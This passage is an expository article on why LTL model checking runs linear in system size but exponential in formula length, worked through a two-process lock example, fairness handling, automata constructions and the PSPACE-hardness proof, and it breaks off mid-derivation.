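# Model size and formula size in the cost of LTL model checking

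## What LTL model checking asks and how its cost is measured

Model checking automatically decides whether a system meets a requirement. An engineer supplies the system as a finite graph of states and the requirement as a logical formula. A program searches the graph and either confirms that the formula holds for every possible behaviour of the system or returns a behaviour that violates it. In LTL model checking, the formula is written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic of infinite sequences that Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977. The method suits systems with no natural stopping point, such as network protocols and hardware controllers. Vardi, in *Alternating Automata and Program Verification*, says the method is important because many synchronization and communication protocols have finitely many states.

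The standard algorithm for LTL model checking takes time linear in the size of the system and exponential in the length of the formula. The problem as a whole is PSPACE-complete, a sign that it is very hard in the worst case.

### Transition systems and the two-process lock

A transition system M is a finite graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are possible steps. Each state is labeled with the atomic propositions, or simple statements, that are true in it. A run is an infinite path that starts in an initial state. A traffic light that alternates between red and green is a transition system whose only run from red is red, green, red, green, and so on. Vardi assumes for convenience that every state has at least one successor, so a program that halts is treated as repeating its last state forever.

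The running example comes from Baier and Katoen's *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), a standard textbook. Two processes share one lock. Each process is idle, trying to get the lock, or critical, meaning that it holds the lock and is doing the work the lock protects. A trying process can become critical only when the lock is free, and it takes the lock in the same step. A critical process releases the lock and returns to idle. In the table, the first letter of a state's name gives the condition of process 1, and the second gives that of process 2.

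| State | Process 1 | Process 2 | Lock | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ii (initial) | idle | idle | free | ti, it |
| ti | trying | idle | free | ci, tt |
| it | idle | trying | free | tt, ic |
| tt | trying | trying | free | ct, tc |
| ci | critical | idle | taken | ii, ct |
| ic | idle | critical | taken | ii, tc |
| ct | critical | trying | taken | it |
| tc | trying | critical | taken | ti |

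The size of a transition system, |M|, counts states and transitions together. Here it is 8 + 14 = 22.

For a real system, engineers write a description D instead of a table like this one. D may be a program, a circuit or a set of components, and a tool generates M from it. Baier and Katoen describe each process by a small graph of control locations whose edges carry conditions and assignments to variables. A state of the generated system consists of a location for every process and a value for every variable. With two processes, three locations per process and a lock that is free or taken, there are 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. Only the eight in the table are reachable from the initial state. The other ten include the two states in which both processes are critical, and states such as "nobody critical, lock taken".

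The transition system has to be generated from the description as a whole. Baier and Katoen give the example of two processes that share a variable x, initially 3, where one doubles x and the other adds 1 to it. Building a transition system for each process separately and then combining the two would produce a state in which x is 6 for one process and 4 for the other. Merging the descriptions first avoids this and gives a final value of 7 or 8, depending on which process moves first.

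*Model Checking* (Blondin and Ashok, 2018), a set of university exercises, gives the same lock as an eleven-line program in Promela, a modelling language. One keyword makes checking that the lock is free and taking it a single indivisible step. Without that keyword, both processes could find the lock free before either had taken it, and both could become critical, so a small edit to D can change M enough to reverse the answer. A number in the program sets how many processes run. Changing it from 2 to 10 makes the text one character longer but raises the number of reachable states from 8 to 6,144. This growth is called state explosion.

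### Formulas about runs

An LTL formula combines atomic propositions with the usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "implies") and with operators that refer to later positions on a run. Two operators suffice, and the other two are abbreviations. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, defines truth at a position i of a run as follows, here with examples from the lock, in which i1, t1 and c1 mean that process 1 is idle, trying or critical:

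- X φ ("next") holds at i if φ holds at i + 1. The formula G((c1 ∧ t2) → X i1) is true of every run of the lock, since the only way out of state ct is for process 1 to release.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j. The formula t1 U c1 means that process 1 keeps trying until it is critical, and that it does become critical.
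- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ. F c1 means that process 1 is critical now or at some later time.
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F¬φ. G ¬c1 means that process 1 is never critical from now on.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the run's first position, and M satisfies a formula if every run of M does. The size of a formula φ, written |φ|, is the number of symbols in it, not counting brackets.

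The lock has two requirements, each expressed by a formula of size 5. The first, G¬(c1 ∧ c2), means that the processes are never critical at the same time. The second, G(t1 → F c1), means that whenever process 1 is trying, it eventually becomes critical.

Mutual exclusion, the first requirement, is a safety property, so any run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps. It can be checked by searching the reachable states for one in which two processes are in their critical sections. The table contains no such state, so the requirement holds.

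The second requirement is a liveness property, which means that any finite beginning could still continue into a run that satisfies it. However long process 1 has been trying, it might succeed at the next step. A counterexample therefore has to be an infinite run. The lock has one, which starts at ii and then repeats ti, tt, tc forever. Process 2 takes the lock on every round and process 1 never gets it, so the requirement fails. This run still has a finite description, as a short lead-in followed by a loop of three states, and model checkers search for counterexamples of this form.

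LTL is "linear" because a formula applies to one run at a time. *Basics of Model Checking* (Schmitz, 2015) illustrates this with a server that has two states, request and acknowledgement. The server can remain in the request state forever, so "every request eventually leads to an acknowledgement" is false in LTL. In a branching logic, which evaluates formulas on the tree of possible futures, the corresponding formula is true because every request has some branch that leads to an acknowledgement.

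### Fairness assumptions

Most engineers would ask how the lock chooses between waiting processes before calling the starving run a design fault. The table leaves that choice open in state tt. Baier and Katoen model concurrency by interleaving, in which processes move one at a time in any order. Unless they state otherwise, this includes orders in which one process moves forever and another never does. A fairness assumption excludes such runs.

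Fairness comes in two common strengths. Weak fairness excludes runs in which, from some point on, a step is always possible but never happens. It does not exclude the starving run, which passes through state tc on every round, because process 1 cannot take the lock in tc. Strong fairness excludes runs in which a step is possible infinitely often but happens only finitely often. It does exclude the starving run, because process 1 can take the lock in ti and tt, which the run visits infinitely often. The second requirement then holds.

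LTL can express the assumption itself. One version, with "free" for the state of the lock, is

(GF(t1 ∧ free) → GF c1) → G(t1 → F c1).

GF means "infinitely often", and the part before the main arrow is the strong fairness condition. The formula has 15 symbols, compared with 5 for the requirement alone. *Mutual Exclusion (Fairness)*, part of the documentation for the model checker ProB, uses the same lock with a slightly stronger goal, that both processes become critical infinitely often. This goal also needs weak fairness for the requests, since a process that stays idle forever never becomes critical. The documentation gives ProB the fairness conditions as separate constraints, because including them in the formula would cause an exponential blow-up and the check would not finish in any reasonable time.

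A better design can remove the need for the assumption. Peterson's algorithm of 1981, Baier and Katoen's next example, does this, but its description needs an extra variable to record whose turn it is. A process that starts to wait gives the turn to the other process. If process 2 leaves its critical section and requests entry again while process 1 is still waiting, it gives process 1 priority, so the loop that starves process 1 disappears.

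### Büchi automata

Model checkers turn the formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine that recognises runs. It has finitely many states, some of them accepting, and reads an infinite word one letter at a time. In model checking, a letter is the set of propositions true at one position of a run. The automaton may be nondeterministic, with several possible moves on the same letter. It accepts a word if at least one way of reading it visits an accepting state infinitely often. Vardi pictures a green light that is on whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. A finite word is accepted if the light is on at the end, and an infinite word is accepted if the light comes on infinitely many times.

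Model checking uses the automaton for the negated formula, which accepts exactly the runs that break the requirement. The negation of G(t1 → F c1) is F(t1 ∧ G¬c1), which means that at some point process 1 is trying and from then on it is never critical. A two-state automaton is enough. It starts in a waiting state, where it can stay on any letter. When it reads a letter with t1 and without c1, it may also move to the second state, which is accepting. It can stay there only while c1 is false, and a letter with c1 leaves it with no move. On the starving run, the automaton can move at the second position and stay in the accepting state forever, so it accepts. On a run where process 1 always gets the lock in the end, every move to the accepting state eventually leaves the automaton with no move.

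Nondeterminism matters in this construction. Vardi's example is FGp, "from some point on, p always holds", which a two-state nondeterministic automaton recognises and no deterministic Büchi automaton does. Suppose there were a deterministic one. It would have to visit an accepting state after some finite stretch of p, then again after a single ¬p and another finite stretch of p, and so on for any number of rounds. With finitely many states, the automaton would be in the same state after two different rounds. Repeating the letters between them forever would give a word that it accepts although p fails infinitely often.

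The translation adds negligible overhead for two-state automata such as these. In the worst case, though, the number of states in the automaton is exponential in |φ|, which causes the exponential term in the running time.

### Some run or every run

Verification is the problem of deciding whether every run of M satisfies φ. Papers on complexity often study whether some run does. The answers can differ for the same formula. For example, some runs of the lock satisfy G(t1 → F c1), such as the one in which process 2 stays idle and process 1 repeatedly passes through t1 and c1, but other runs violate it. M can therefore fail to satisfy φ without satisfying ¬φ, just as the lock satisfies neither G(t1 → F c1) nor its negation.

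The two questions are still related, because every run satisfies φ exactly when no run satisfies ¬φ. A procedure for either question can therefore answer the other if we negate the formula, which adds one symbol, and reverse the answer. The reversal does not matter for PSPACE, because a deterministic machine that solves a problem in polynomial memory can also output the opposite answer. So if the "some run" question is PSPACE-complete, the "every run" question is too. The reversal can matter for other classes, such as NP, which contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short, easily checked proofs, and coNP, which contains those whose "no" answers do. Schmitz considers a small logic whose only temporal operator means "at some later point". Its "some run" question is NP-complete, while its "every run" question is coNP-complete.

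### Measures of cost

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the input. The definition sets no separate limit on time, and because n bits of memory have 2ⁿ possible contents, a machine can run for an exponential number of steps without needing more memory. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in PSPACE, including every problem in NP.

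This classification uses only the length of the whole input, so it doesn't separate the size of the system from the size of the formula. Vardi uses three measures to distinguish them. Program complexity is the complexity as the system grows while the formula stays fixed. For a formula such as G(t1 → F c1), it is how hard it is to recognise the systems that satisfy it. Formula complexity, which Vardi calls specification complexity, is the complexity as the formula grows while the system stays fixed. Combined complexity lets both grow. Schmitz calls the first measure "data complexity", a term borrowed from databases, and justifies it by observing that specifications are often simple, so the interesting question is how an algorithm scales to large systems. For LTL, program complexity is very low, comparable to that of finding a path in a directed graph, while formula complexity is already PSPACE-complete.

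Low program complexity does not guarantee a practical algorithm. An algorithm that took |M| to the power |φ| steps would be polynomial for each fixed formula, but would need 10⁶⁰ steps for a system of size one million and a formula of size 10. Fixed-parameter tractability excludes such running times. It requires an algorithm that runs in time f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, k is a chosen parameter, f may grow arbitrarily fast, and the exponent c does not depend on k. With k = |φ|, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ · |M| steps would need about a billion steps for the same system and formula, which is a routine computation. LTL model checking is fixed-parameter tractable with c = 1.

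All of these measures take M, written out state by state, as the input. Using D as the input instead gives a different problem with a different complexity, even though the engineer is asking the same question.

### Four views of what governs the cost

LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, yet research groups have built LTL model checkers and used them successfully. Demri and Schnoebelen ask what makes the logic feasible in practice. The common answer is that the formulas people check are short and simple, so the exponential factor stays small and the running time is in effect linear in the size of the system M. Others hold that formula length matters in practice, because requirements grow once they include fairness assumptions and the details of an actual design. Others consider the formula a distraction, because M is usually exponentially larger than the description D that generates it,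 so an algorithm linear in |M| already contains the larger exponential. Still others object to measuring a system by its number of states, arguing that tools which handle large sets of states at once depend more on the system's structure than on how many states it has.

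## The view that short formulas make checking linear

The claim that formula length hardly matters began as a defence of LTL against branching-time logic. Leslie Lamport's 1980 paper *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'* divided the temporal logics of programs into two kinds. In Pnueli's logic, which Lamport called linear time, a statement that is not always true is eventually false. Lamport noticed that when most computer scientists said a program does not always give the right answer, they meant that it might give a wrong one. Branching-time logics capture this second meaning of "not always".

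The branching-time logic at the centre of the dispute was CTL, or computation tree logic. It puts a path quantifier, A ("on every path") or E ("on some path"), directly in front of each temporal operator. The lock's second requirement becomes AG(t1 → AF c1). Each subformula is then either true or false at a state, so a program can label every state with the subformulas true there, starting with the shortest. In 1983 Clarke, Emerson and Sistla did this in time proportional to |M| · |φ|. This method does not work for LTL, because F c1 can be true on one run from a state and false on another. Sistla and Clarke had shown in 1982 that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. Emerson and Lei (1985), in *Modalities for Model Checking*, list this difference in complexity among the advantages that others had cited for branching time.

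Lichtenstein and Pnueli answered in *Checking That Finite State Concurrent Programs Satisfy Their Linear Specification* (1985) that |M| and |φ| must be counted separately, which the PSPACE result does not do. They gave an algorithm whose running time is linear in |M| and exponential only in |φ|. They also observed that, in practice, the most interesting properties have short formulas. State graphs, however, can be very large. If both points are right, the exponential factor is a tolerable constant, and what matters is the linear growth in |M|. According to Emerson and Lei, Lichtenstein and Pnueli concluded that linear time is at least as good as branching time for model checking, and possibly better, because LTL can express kinds of fairness that CTL cannot.

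Emerson and Lei were replying to a manuscript of July 1984, whose bound they give as quadratic in |M|. The published bound is linear, as *Another Look at LTL Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and Hamaguchi) and *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) both report.

### The atom graph

The algorithm searches for a run that violates the requirement. For the lock's second requirement, such a run satisfies F(t1 ∧ G¬c1). Since G¬c1 abbreviates ¬F c1, the formula is F p, where p stands for t1 ∧ ¬F c1 and means that process 1 is trying and will never be critical.

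The first step is to list the formula's closure, which contains every subformula and its negation. For every subformula that begins with F or has U as its main operator, the closure also contains that subformula with X in front. For F p, the closure consists of t1, c1, F c1, X F c1, p, F p, X F p and the negations of these. The closure's size is proportional to the length of the formula.

The second step is to build atoms. An atom is a pair (s, K), where s is a state of M and K is a set of formulas from the closure. K is a complete guess about what is true on some run from s, and it has to satisfy these rules:

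- K contains a proposition exactly when the proposition is true in s.
- For every formula in the closure, K contains either the formula or its negation, and never both.
- K contains a conjunction exactly when it contains both parts.
- K contains α U β exactly when it contains β, or contains both α and X(α U β). For F β, this means that K contains β or X F β.

Under the rules, the state and the truth values of the X formulas determine everything else in K. In state tt, for example, t1 is true and c1 is false. If X F c1 is false and X F p is true, then F c1 is false, so p is true, and so is F p. The closure of F p has two X formulas, so each state has four atoms, and the lock's eight states have 32 in total.

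The algorithm then adds an edge from atom (s, K) to atom (s′, K′) if M has a transition from s to s′ and, for every formula X α in the closure, K contains X α exactly when K′ contains α. The second condition ensures that every guess about the next position agrees with the next atom.

An infinite path through this graph that starts at an atom containing F p may not satisfy F p. The rules allow F p to hold at each position because it holds at the next, even if p never becomes true. The final step excludes such paths by examining strongly connected components, which are maximal sets of nodes in which every node can reach every other. Lichtenstein and Pnueli call a component self-fulfilling if it has at least one edge and, whenever one of its atoms contains α U β, some atom in the component contains β.

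The lock has an example of each kind. Take the atoms in which X F c1 is false and X F p is true, and leave out the states where process 1 is critical. They form two components:

- The atoms for ii, it and ic form a loop in which process 1 stays idle while process 2 repeatedly uses the lock. All three atoms contain F p, but none contains p, because process 1 is never trying. This component is not self-fulfilling.
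- The atoms for ti, tt and tc form the loop that starves process 1. All three contain both F p and p, so the component is self-fulfilling.

An edge leads from the atom for ii to the atom for ti. The search can therefore start from an atom for the initial state that contains F p and reach a self-fulfilling component. It finds the run that starts in ii and then repeats ti, tt, tc forever.

Reaching a self-fulfilling component is sufficient because a path can cycle through all of the component's atoms forever, so β eventually occurs for every formula α U β on the path. It is also necessary. Any infinite path in a finite graph eventually stays inside one component. If an atom in that component contains α U β, then a route through the component from that atom to the path either reaches β along the way or joins the path with α U β still outstanding. In the second case, β occurs on the path itself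 if the path is a genuine run.

### The time bound

Let k be the number of temporal operators in the formula, which is at most |φ|. The closure has at most k X formulas, and their truth determines the rest of an atom, so each state of M gives at most 2ᵏ atoms. Each transition of M joins at most 2ᵏ atoms to at most 2ᵏ others, which gives at most 4ᵏ edges. The whole atom graph therefore has size at most

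|M| · 4ᵏ = |M| · 2^O(|φ|).

A standard algorithm finds all strongly connected components in time linear in the size of the graph. Checking whether each component is self-fulfilling multiplies the time by at most |φ|. The exponential factor absorbs this, so the total time is |M| · 2^O(|φ|).

For the lock, |M| is 22 and k is 2, so the bound is 22 · 16 = 352. For longer formulas, two factors that are both 2^O(|φ|) can differ greatly. With ten temporal operators, 2ᵏ is about a thousand and 4ᵏ is about a million.

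### The automata version

The atom graph combines the formula with the system from the start. Vardi and Wolper (1986) separate them in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification*. For any temporal formula φ, they build an automaton that accepts exactly the runs on which φ is true. The runs of the system M also form a set of infinite words, and M satisfies φ if the automaton accepts every word in that set.

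To test this, Vardi and Wolper's method negates the formula and builds the automaton for ¬φ directly. The alternative is to build the automaton for φ, construct a second automaton that accepts everything the first rejects, and look for a run of M that the second accepts. As Vardi explains, the known constructions for complementing a Büchi automaton are exponential in the size of the automaton, which is already exponential in |φ|.

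Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give the general construction. The states of the automaton are the consistent sets of subformulas, which are similar to the sets K in the atoms but are not paired with a state of M. For a U (¬a ∧ b), the closure has eight formulas, counting negations, and only six of its subsets are complete and consistent. Each formula α U β adds an acceptance condition, which requires the automaton to infinitely often visit a set that either lacks α U β or contains β. These conditions replace the self-fulfilling test. A strict Büchi automaton has only one set of accepting states, so the last step copies the automaton once for each condition and moves from one copy to the next when the current condition is met. This multiplies the number of states by at most |φ|, and the total remains 2^O(|φ|).

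A tool that handles the formula separately from the system can shrink the automaton before combining it with the system. For F(t1 ∧ G¬c1), the general construction gives eleven consistent sets, but the automaton from the previous section has two states, a waiting state W and an accepting state N in which process 1 must never again be critical.

The product pairs each state of M with a state of the automaton. A pair (s, q) means that the system is in s and the automaton is in q, about to read the label of s. A step of the product is a step of both at once. The product for the lock has at most 8 × 2 = 16 pairs, and 13 of them are reachable from (ii, W). All eight pairs with W are reachable, along with these five:

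| Pair | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|
| (ti, N) | (ci, N), (tt, N) |
| (tt, N) | (ct, N), (tc, N) |
| (tc, N) | (ti, N) |
| (ci, N) | none |
| (ct, N) | none |

The last two pairs have no successors because the automaton cannot read a letter that contains c1 when it is in N. A violating run exists if and only if the product has a reachable cycle through an accepting pair, and the first three rows form such a cycle.

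Tools that store states individually usually find such a cycle by nested depth-first search. Vardi's *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* credits the search to a 1989 paper by Courcoubetis, Vardi, Yannakakis and Wolper. Depth-first search follows edges as far as it can before backing up. In the nested version, an outer search goes through the reachable pairs. Each time it has explored everything beyond an accepting pair and is about to back out of it, it starts an inner depth-first search for a path from that pair back to itself.

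The inner search keeps its own record of visited pairs and doesn't clear it when it restarts from a different accepting pair. Each pair is therefore visited at most twice, and the total time is linear in the size of the product. Keeping the old marks does not cause the search to miss a cycle. Suppose an inner search from a fails after marking a pair on a cycle through b, and the outer search later starts an inner search from b. Then b is reachable from a. Depth-first search can backtrack from a before b only if a is also on a cycle, and the inner search from a would have found that cycle instead of failing.

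On the lock, suppose the outer search goes from (ii, W) to (ti, W) and then lets the automaton move, which leads to (tt, N), (tc, N) and (ti, N) in turn. It next tries (ci, N), which is a dead end. Just before the outer search backtracks from (ti, N), the inner search starts there and returns to (ti, N) through (tt, N) and (tc, N). The outer search's current path is the lead-in, and the inner search's path is the loop. Dropping the automaton's half of each pair gives the starving run.

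This search visited only six pairs. It can generate pairs from the system description and the formula as needed, so the others never have to be in memory. The saving depends on finding a violation early. When the requirement holds, the search must visit every reachable pair to confirm that.

With an automaton of 2^O(|φ|) states and a search linear in the product, the running time is again |M| · 2^O(|φ|).

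### Fairness inside the search

Strong fairness excludes the starving run, but writing the condition into the formula raises the number of temporal operators from two to six. The factor 4ᵏ therefore rises from 16 to 4,096. A similar condition for process 2 would add four more operators and multiply the bound by another 256.

Emerson and Lei showed how to leave fairness out of the formula and enforce it during the search. Their method handles any list of conditions of the form

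GF a ∨ FG b.

Strong fairness for process 1 has this form, with c1 as a and ¬(t1 ∧ free) as b. It holds when either process 1 is critical infinitely often, or from some point on it is never trying while the lock is free. Büchi acceptance also has this form, with "the automaton is in an accepting state" as a and false as b.

The method examines one strongly connected component at a time. If every condition has its a true somewhere in the component, a run can circle through all of those states forever, and that run is fair. Otherwise, some condition's a is false throughout the component. A fair run that stays there must satisfy that condition through its b, so the algorithm deletes every state where b is false. The remaining states may split into smaller components, and the algorithm repeats the test on each of them with that condition removed.

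In the lock's product, the only component with accepting pairs consists of (ti, N), (tt, N) and (tc, N). Process 1 is not critical in any of them. The algorithm therefore deletes (ti, N) and (tt, N), the pairs in which process 1 is trying and the lock is free. Only (tc, N) is left, and it has no edge to itself. No fair run violates the requirement, so it holds.

Each round uses up one condition, so the time grows in proportion to the total length of the conditions. Ten fairness conditions take about ten times as long to check as one, rather than 256^9 times as long, as the bound above would give. Nested depth-first search as described can't check strong fairness, because it looks for a cycle through one accepting pair, and strong fairness depends on everything a cycle visits and avoids.

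Emerson and Lei prove that the problem is NP-complete for arbitrary Boolean combinations of GF and FG, and rewriting such a combination into their form can make it exponentially longer. They found, however, that weak fairness, strong fairness and most other kinds of fairness in the literature fit the form with little or no lengthening. They were also surprised that finding a path that visits each of n kinds of state infinitely often takes linear time, while finding one that visits each kind at least once is NP-hard. The second problem is harder because visiting one state may cut off the way to another, whereas inside a strongly connected component a path can always go back.

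A tool with this feature can therefore keep |φ| at 5 for the lock, even when the answer depends on fairness. This supports Lichtenstein and Pnueli's observation about short formulas, since fairness is one of the most common reasons formulas grow. The feature does not help with requirements that are long for other reasons.

### Fixed-parameter tractability

In modern terms, Lichtenstein and Pnueli proved that LTL model checking is fixed-parameter tractable in |φ|, where the factor that depends on the formula is f(|φ|) = 2^O(|φ|). For any fixed formula, doubling the system's size therefore at most roughly doubles the worst-case time. Each extra temporal operator can multiply the time by as much as four.

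The theorem is undisputed, and it is compatible with PSPACE-completeness because the hard cases are those in which the formula grows with the system. Its practical value depends on the observation that interesting properties have short formulas. No proof can establish this, because it depends on which requirements engineers write and how large the automata for those requirements are.

### The reply from branching time

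Emerson and Lei did not dispute that the two sizes should be counted separately. They accepted the algorithm but used it to argue that branching time is always better for model checking, because any algorithm for LTL yields one of the same order of complexity for CTL*, a logic that contains both LTL and CTL. In CTL*, a path quantifier can precede any LTL formula, and quantified formulas can be nested.

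Emerson and Lei's algorithm works through a formula from the inside out. For example, AG EF c1 means that from every state the lock can reach, process 1 can still become critical, which LTL cannot express. The algorithm first uses the LTL checker to find the states that have a run satisfying F c1. All eight of the lock's states do. It labels those states with a new proposition Q and replaces EF c1 by Q. This leaves AG Q, an ordinary LTL question about every run, which the checker decides in a second call. The number of calls is at most the length of the formula, and each call deals with only one piece of it. Path quantifiers therefore add "(essentially) nothing", in their words, to the work of checking.

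If the exponential factor is acceptable for LTL because formulas are short, it is equally acceptable for CTL*. The reply thus uses a defence of linear time to argue for the larger logic, without disputing the claim about checking time. Emerson and Lei also trace the exponential more exactly, to the LTL formula that follows a path quantifier. CTL is quick to check because it allows only one temporal operator there. A long CTL* formula made of many short LTL pieces is therefore still quick to check. Checking time depends mainly on the length of the longest piece, and the total length adds only a modest factor.

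The dispute went on for almost a decade with little evidence from running programs. In 1994, Clarke and colleagues wrote that practical LTL tools were "virtually non-existent" because the algorithms looked harder to implement. They knew of no experiment comparing the two logics, so they ran one. Their translator turns an LTL formula into extra variables and fairness constraints for SMV, an existing CTL model checker. They tested two hardware designs, a distributed mutual exclusion circuit and a bus arbiter, with two requirements that both logics can express. The safety requirement was that no two users are acknowledged at once, and the liveness requirement was G(req → F ack), the same pattern as the lock's second requirement.

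| Circuit and requirement | Reachable states, LTL relative to CTL | Time, LTL relative to CTL |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion circuit, safety | 2 times | 1.0 to 1.2 times |
| Mutual exclusion circuit, liveness | 4 times | 1.8 to 3.0 times |
| Bus arbiter, safety | 2 times | 1.0 to 2.1 times |
| Bus arbiter, liveness | 4 times | 1.1 to 2.6 times |

The number of states grew by the factor of 2ᵏ that the count of atoms predicts, with one temporal operator in the safety formula and two in the liveness formula. Running time grew less because SMV handles sets of states together instead of one by one. But the paper's opening summary, that LTL needed at most twice the time and space of CTL, slightly understates the difference. On the smallest mutual exclusion circuit, the liveness check took 1,261 seconds in LTL and 426 in CTL. On the largest, with 82 million reachable states, it took about 53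 hours in LTL and 27 in CTL. The arbiter runs all finished within two seconds, so their ratios are less informative.

The exponential factor was clearly manageable for these formulas. But to keep the comparison fair, Clarke and colleagues chose requirements that CTL could also express, and those requirements have one or two temporal operators. The experiment therefore tests only short formulas, for which Lichtenstein and Pnueli had said there would be no trouble. Clarke and colleagues concluded only that LTL checking looks efficient when the formula is "not excessively complicated".

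Vardi (1998) took the case for linear time further in *Linear vs. Branching Time*, calling the computational advantage of branching time "perhaps illusory". On a range of verification problems beyond the basic one, Vardi found linear time no harder than branching time and often easier. Three years later, in *Branching vs. Linear Time: Final Showdown*, Vardi reported that CTL was still the dominant specification language in industry, partly because of the old argument about complexity. By then Vardi's main complaint was that engineers found CTL unintuitive and hard to use.

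Industry moved toward linear time. According to Vardi's history, Intel's engineers found that CTL could not express enough of their requirements, and the company released a linear-time language, ForSpec, in 2000. PSL, the industry standard whose base language was chosen in 2003, is LTL with regular expressions and some hardware features. In July 2009 Edmund Clarke, who had helped invent CTL model checking, wrote in an email that Vardi later quoted: "I no longer want to be considered a proponent of Branching Time Logic."

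Vardi helped design ForSpec and is a partisan in this dispute, but the account of Intel's decision is still informative about cost. Intel rejected both CTL and plain LTL because they were not expressive enough. Working LTL model checkers existed by the mid-1990s, so nobody at Intel doubted that linear-time checking was feasible. The exponential in |φ| was evidently no obstacle to adoption, although the history gives no figures for the length of Intel's formulas or the time taken to check them.

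## The view that formula length is a real cost

Lichtenstein and Pnueli's defence holds only while formulas stay short. The case that length matters rests on Sistla and Clarke's proof that LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, which they announced in 1982 and published in full in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics* (1985). The upper bound places the problem in PSPACE, and the lower bound shows that no problem in PSPACE is harder. In the lower-bound proof, almost all of the difficulty comes from the formula.

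### Checking a formula in little memory

Lichtenstein and Pnueli's algorithm stores the whole atom graph and searches it for a path into a self-fulfilling loop. A nondeterministic program can look for such a path while storing only the atom it has reached. It guesses each next atom and answers "yes" if any series of guesses succeeds.

The program keeps the current atom, a copy of the atom where it guessed that the loop begins, and a step counter. For each formula α U β it also keeps two bits, which record whether α U β and β have occurred in the loop so far. Before each move it checks that M has the transition and that the X formulas agree, then overwrites the old atom with the new one. It succeeds if it gets back to the start of the loop and, for every α U β that occurred in the loop, β also occurred there.

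The counter stops the program from running forever. Katoen (2019), in *Complexity of LTL Model Checking*, bounds the length of the lead-in by the number of states times 2ᶜ, where c is the size of the closure. A longer lead-in would repeat an atom, and the part between the two visits could be cut out. The bound for the loop is |φ| times larger, because the loop may have to visit a different atom for each until formula. In binary, both bounds take log |M| + O(|φ|) bits.

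Atoms are just as compact. For the lock and the formula F p, an atom takes three bits to identify the state and two to record which X formulas are true. With a million states and 20 X formulas, an atom takes about 40 bits, although the full graph could have about a trillion (2⁴⁰) atoms.

Real computers cannot guess, but Savitch's theorem shows that a program can do without guessing if it uses roughly the square of the memory. To decide whether a path of at most 2ᵏ steps leads from u to v, the program tries every atom w as the midpoint. For each w, it checks for a path of at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps from u to w, then reuses the same memory to check for one from w to v. It therefore stores only one midpoint for each of k levels. In the example, that is 40 levels of 40 bits, or 200 bytes. Lecture slides from LSV, a French computer science laboratory, give the general bound as memory polynomial in |φ|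 + log |M|.

This procedure is too slow to use in practice, and its only purpose is to show that the problem is in PSPACE. Each level tries 2⁴⁰ midpoints and runs two checks on each, so 40 levels can take 2¹⁶⁴⁰ steps, a number with nearly 500 digits. The linear-time algorithm is much faster but needs far more memory.

### Writing a computation as a run

The proof of the lower bound starts with an arbitrary problem in PSPACE. Some Turing machine solves it using N cells of tape, where N is polynomial in the length of the input. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed list of rules. Its configuration consists of the contents of all N cells, the position of the head and the machine's internal state.

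RWTH Aachen's slides describe a transition system whose runs list configurations one after another. It has divider states numbered 0 to N. Between dividers i − 1 and i there is one state for each possible content of cell i, which is either a plain symbol or a symbol with the head on it and the machine in a particular internal state. A run passes through one of these states for each cell and returns from divider N to divider 0, so each configuration takes 2N + 1 positions.

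The system allows every content in every cell, so almost all of its runs are nonsense. The formula has to pick out the runs that are genuine accepting computations. Suppose the machine has three cells and a rule for internal state q: on reading b, write c, move right and switch to state r. One step then looks like this:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | a | b, head in state q | a |
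| After | a | c | a, head in state r |

What a cell contains after a step depends only on what it and its two neighbours contained before. LTL can express this dependence with X, because the same cell always comes round again 2N + 1 positions later. In the example, let (q,b)₂ mean that cell 2 holds b with the head on it in state q, and so on. The rule's effect on cell 3 is

G(((q,b)₂ ∧ X² a₃) → X⁹ (r,a)₃),

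where X² stands for two X operators in a row. Cell 3 comes two positions after cell 2, and its next appearance is seven positions after that.

The whole formula is a conjunction of four parts. The first uses X to list the contents of the initial configuration. The second contains a rule like the one above for every cell and every combination of neighbouring contents. The third requires exactly one head in each configuration, and the fourth uses F to require that the machine eventually accepts. The number of combinations depends on the machine, not its input, so there are on the order of N rules. Each rule has length on the order of N, so the formula has length on the order of N².

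The machine may run for exponentially many steps, but the formula doesn't grow with them, because G applies the same rules at every position. Some run of the system satisfies the formula exactly when the machine accepts its input. LTL model checking is therefore at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

### Hardness on a two-state system

The system in this proof still grows with N, though it is only a ring of free choices. Two more steps reduce it to a fixed two-state system.

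The first step encodes the system as a formula. LSV's slides, which credit the method to Sistla and Clarke, introduce a new proposition for each state of M, meaning that the run is at that state. A formula ψ can then describe M using only X and G, with length at most on the order of |M|². For the lock, ψ would include G(at_ct → X at_it), since the only transition out of state ct goes to state it. M has a run satisfying φ exactly when some infinite word satisfies ψ ∧ φ.

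The second step replaces all the propositions by one. Demri and Schnoebelen (2002), in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*, encode each position of a run with n propositions as a block of 2n + 2 positions with a single proposition A. Writing 1 where A is true and 0 where it is false, a block starts with 11. Then comes a pair of digits for each original proposition, 01 if it is true and 00 if it is false. With t1 and c1 as the original propositions, the lock's states become:

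| States of the lock | t1 | c1 | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ii, it, ic | false | false | 11 00 00 |
| ti, tt, tc | true | false | 11 01 00 |
| ci, ct | false | true | 11 00 01 |

The pattern 110 occurs only at the start of a block, so the formula B = A ∧ XA ∧ XX¬A recognises block starts. From there, t1 becomes X³A and c1 becomes X⁵A. The violation F(t1 ∧ G¬c1) becomes

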